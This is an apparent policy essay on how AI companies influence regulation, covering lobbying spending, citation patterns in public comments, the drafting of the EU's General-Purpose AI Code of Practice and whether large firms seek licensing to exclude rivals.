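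Wei and colleagues report that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. In the EU, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. In American elections, a fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies the industry likes. But Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stronger AI safeguards.

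### What companies tell regulators in public

When an American agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite public comments and consider them before it decides. One worry is that companies use this stage to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the staff to answer.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They found 40 federal consultations on AI, run by 10 agencies, that had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. The consultations had drawn 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed very short submissions, mass campaigns and unreadable files. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

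| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 |
| Businesses | 1.00 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 |
| Universities | 2.40 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses did not cite themselves unusually often. More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 accounted for 55% of these self-citations, and those 38 included more civil society groups than companies. About 42% of the research articles cited were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

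Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. That seems right, but citations are a poor measure of the knowledge that gives AI companies their advantage. If OpenAI told an agency how often its vetting programme had wrongly refused people, it would be supplying a fact that no university could look up, and it would have no source to cite.

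The study also didn't trace whether comments changed any rules. Earlier research it reviews found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence on final rules. But a separate study of 854 federal rules found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Companies also have channels that most other commenters lack, such as private meetings.

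### When safety becomes an argument against regulation

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies also use safety tests to steer governments towards voluntary standards. Companies say their tests are rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, so the public can trust the companies' own safety policies. They add that the science of testing is too new for detailed laws.

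Yew and Judge's main examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that methods of evaluating risk were "nascent" and that officials should help improve them. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of SB 1047, a Californian bill, that the immaturity of these methods was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Both claims can be true. A test may be good enough for a company to act on but too crude to lock into a statute for ten years. Yew and Judge say only that officials should ask what else the safety work achieves, not that it is useless or insincere. A good way to find out is to offer the company a law that requires testing but lets an agency update the tests. If the company still objects, the newness of the science probably wasn't its main concern. Anthropic did better on this than its critics might expect. After California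 amended SB 1047, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The same pair of claims could come up over user licences. An AI company might say its vetting is reliable enough to let it sell a powerful hacking tool, but too new for the government to set standards for. Officials could respond by requiring the company to report how many fake applications, submitted as tests, it approves, without locking it into a particular vetting method.

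Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from its AI Act, and the final law included a partial exemption. This gave companies a reason to call their models "open source" even when they withheld some of what the term usually implies. A user licence that exempted "research tools" or "defensive software" would need to define those terms carefully for the same reason.

### The EU's Code of Practice

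The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI shows what happens when companies help write the rules. The AI Act sets broad duties for developers of these models, and the Code explains in more detail how they can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Code doesn't deal with licensing users, but a standard for vetting them could easily come about in the same way.

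The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, rather than companies, to write the Code. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process, which opened on 30 September 2024. They included AI developers, other businesses, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. Developers were also invited to separate workshops with the experts in each round, because the Code was mainly for them.

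Critics thought these workshops gave developers a large advantage. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that 15 American companies were invited, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other participants had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the experts should answer, and they could not speak from the floor. Some said they were promised minutes of the developers' workshops but never received them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third of the four drafts, when they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

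In January 2025, Google complained to the European Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. They did, but 15 companies talking to the drafters may have more influence than a thousand people voting on questions.

The investigators also obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments, and compared them with the drafts. Several changes went the companies' way between December 2024 and March 2025:

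| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk that developers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Copyright in datasets from other suppliers | Developers must investigate it | Developers make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information |
| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | Developers make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

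Google and Microsoft had asked for the change on discrimination in identical words. That suggests they coordinated, although they compete in selling AI.

Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to accept, because the Commission's own website described the workshops as an extra channel for developers. The Commission would have done better to defend the extra access openly, on the grounds that developers knew most about what the Code would require of them.

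It is less certain whether the access caused the changes. The experts said in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that feedback had led to "substantial changes". But they also had their own reason for moving discrimination off the main list. They thought businesses that use a model to build products, such as tools for sorting job applications, were better placed to prevent discrimination than the model's developer. The US government was also pressing the Commission to weaken the Code, so the companies' workshops weren't the only source of pressure.

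The argument about job-sorting tools is plausible, but shifting duties away from developers could make AI products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which one company develops a general-purpose system and another adapts it for a particular use. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the second company can make the final product less safe than having no rules at all, while suitable rules for both companies can improve safety and performance. A weak user licence might backfire similarly if developers put less effort into their models' safeguards because someone else was checking the users.

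The campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. One, Wavestone, had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. A specialist in public management told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. The consultants mostly organised meetings, but according to insiders they also summarised written feedback, which is sensitive because the drafters may never read a point that the summary leaves out. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog.

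The experts finished the Code in July 2025. It still left discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights off the list of risks that every developer must assess, but it required developers to look for further serious risks that their models might create. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* describes this as an attempted compromise. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said that developers had "obtained important concessions" but that parliamentarians had also secured protections for fundamental rights and copyright (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, but Meta refused.

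There is strong evidence that developers had better access than anyone else, and fair evidence that they used it to weaken some provisions. It is much harder to show that the public ended up worse off, since a stricter Code might have had fewer signatories. But the Commission may have conceded more than it needed to, because companies that did not sign would still have had to obey the Act.

### Do big companies want licences to keep rivals out?

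So far the companies have mostly tried to weaken rules. A popular theory about licensing predicts instead that the biggest companies will ask for strict rules because small rivals can't afford to follow them.

The incentive is real. Suppose a licence costs any AI company $5 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. That is 25% of revenue for a start-up with sales of $20 million, but 0.05% for a company with sales of $10 billion. The large company gains from the licence if

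G > F + D

Here G is the extra profit the company makes when rivals leave the market, F is the cost of complying, and D is what it loses through delays and other restrictions.

Suppose the licence drives out ten of these start-ups, and the large company picks up half of their $200 million in sales. If it keeps 20% of that as profit, G is $20 million, so it comes out $15 million ahead after paying for the licence. But if the licence also delays one of its releases by a week, and the delay costs it a tenth of that week's sales, D is about $19 million and the company loses roughly $4 million overall. The theory works best for rules that involve a lot of paperwork but hardly slow the large company down. It also applies only when the rivals are small, since a $5 million licence would not protect OpenAI from Google.

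Dickinson argues that rules written for a particular technology tend to entrench large companies, because the benefits go to a few well-organised firms while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues described a mild version of this, in which a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it has little to change while its competitors have to catch up.

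There is more evidence against the theory as an account of what AI companies have lobbied for. In Wei and colleagues' study, most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that barriers to entry were a current aim. One thought the idea made little sense because training a model could cost a billion dollars, which already kept small firms out.

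The fight over SB 1047 also seems to count against the theory, but only weakly. The bill would have imposed safety requirements on the developers of a narrow class of very advanced models. Large parts of the technology industry opposed it, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. OpenAI was against it, Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended version, and California's governor vetoed it. Because the bill was aimed at the largest developers and would have spared most small ones, it would have imposed costs on big companies without giving them much protection from rivals. Their opposition doesn't show how they would respond to a rule that hurt start-ups more.

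OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, when it was well ahead of its competitors, but had stopped by 2025. If licensing had looked like an easy way to shut out rivals, the company would have had good reason to keep calling for it. It may have changed its mind because the politics had changed, or because licences would have slowed it down while others caught up.

Companies can also have selfish reasons for accusing each other of seeking regulatory capture, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations. An investor in small AI companies gains if lawmakers see every safety rule as a plot by OpenAI. Lawmakers should therefore look at what a rule would cost a small company, regardless of who is complaining about it.

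Rules can keep rivals out even when nobody intends them to. Ball points out that a threshold set at today's most advanced models will soon cover much more ordinary ones, and so will reach smaller firms that may be unable to comply. User licences carry a related risk, because security companies that already had them would have a motive to oppose making the application easier.

### Why drafters need the companies

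A government that shut AI companies out of the drafting would make avoidable mistakes. Suppose a draft rule required AI companies to keep a record of everything approved security researchers typed, and to store it for five years. OpenAI might object that thieves could steal these records and learn about an enormous number of unfixed flaws. OpenAI would be right, even though dropping the requirement would also save it money.

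Officials can often separate the useful part of such advice from the selfish part. They could ask people who maintain software whether the danger is real. They could then propose an alternative that protects the records but costs OpenAI just as much, such as having a separate organisation store them in encrypted form. If OpenAI rejected that too, cost was probably a large part of its original objection.

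Companies are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write. This matters most when the rules are voluntary, as they would be under the industry's planned Standards Authority. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the EU's Code would be "a joke" if developers didn't sign it. But the need for their signatures gave developers bargaining power they wouldn't have had over an ordinary law. A government that can make the rules compulsory if talks fail can draw on developers' knowledge while conceding less to them.

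### How well the safeguards work

Publishing drafts of the EU's Code helped outsiders see exactly which words had changed, but the drafts didn't show who had asked for the changes. Campaigners worked that out partly from confidential papers. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence enough. Transparency would do more if drafters had to publish every proposed change, who proposed it, and why they accepted or rejected it. Lobbyists might then phone instead, so officials would also have to record those calls.

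Public-interest groups need funding as well as an invitation to take part. Many of those working on the Code relied on one or two people to follow the whole process, and had little time to comment on long drafts. Twenty full-time specialists at €100,000 each would cost €2 million a year, less than 6% of what the five largest technology companies spent on all their EU lobbying in 2025. The government shouldn't choose the groups alone, since it might prefer ones that rarely criticise it. The groups should also be involved from the start, because the first draft determines much of what people argue about later.

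A public body should have the final say, including the power to change individual provisions. The European Commission and a board of EU governments approved the Code (European Commission (2025)). A member of the European Parliament then complained that the Code seemed to excuse developers from keeping some of the energy-use records that the AI Act requires. According to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. A body that can only approve or reject a whole code will tend to accept small faults, because rejecting the code over one paragraph would be drastic. A company that knows this can focus on getting small changes into an otherwise good code.

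Scheduled reviews are especially useful in AI, because they let officials raise a threshold before it covers ordinary businesses. They also give lobbyists another chance to change the rule, and large companies can afford to lobby at every review. If a review stalls, the delay benefits the rule's opponents if the rule lapses, and those it protects from competition if it continues. A licence requirement for hacking tools is useful for only a few months, so it should lapse unless officials renew it. A requirement for the most dangerous biological tools should stay in force until officials decide to end it, so that a missed deadline cannot remove it.
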